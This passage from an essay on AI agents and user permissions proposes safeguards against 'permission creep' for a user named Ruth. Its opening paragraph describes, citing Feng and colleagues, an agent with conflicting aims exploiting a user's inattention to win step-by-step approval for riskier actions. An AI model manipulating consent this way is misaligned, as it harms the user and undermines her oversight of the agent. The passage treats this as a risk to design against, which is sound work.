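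The same could happen without the company intending it. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit her inattention and gradually persuade her to approve riskier actions. She might agree to each small extension even though she would have refused all of them together if she had seen them at the start.

Some simple rules make this harder. An offer of wider permission should cover only the kind of action Ruth has just been approving, so that agreeing to automatic electricity payments doesn't authorise payments to strangers. The offer should also include the agent's record on that kind of action. If she declines, the agent shouldn't ask again until something relevant has changed. Revoking a permission should take no more taps than granting it. Permissions for costly actions could also expire after a few months, which would apply Shavit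 and colleagues' time-out to permission settings.

A company can test whether users grant permissions because they are persuaded or because they are tired of being asked. It could ask a random group of users less often for a few weeks, then offer everyone the same wider permission with the same record. If that group accepts much less often, many of the others probably accepted to stop the requests. Ruth can run a rougher test by opening her list of permissions on a quiet morning and asking herself which she would grant again.
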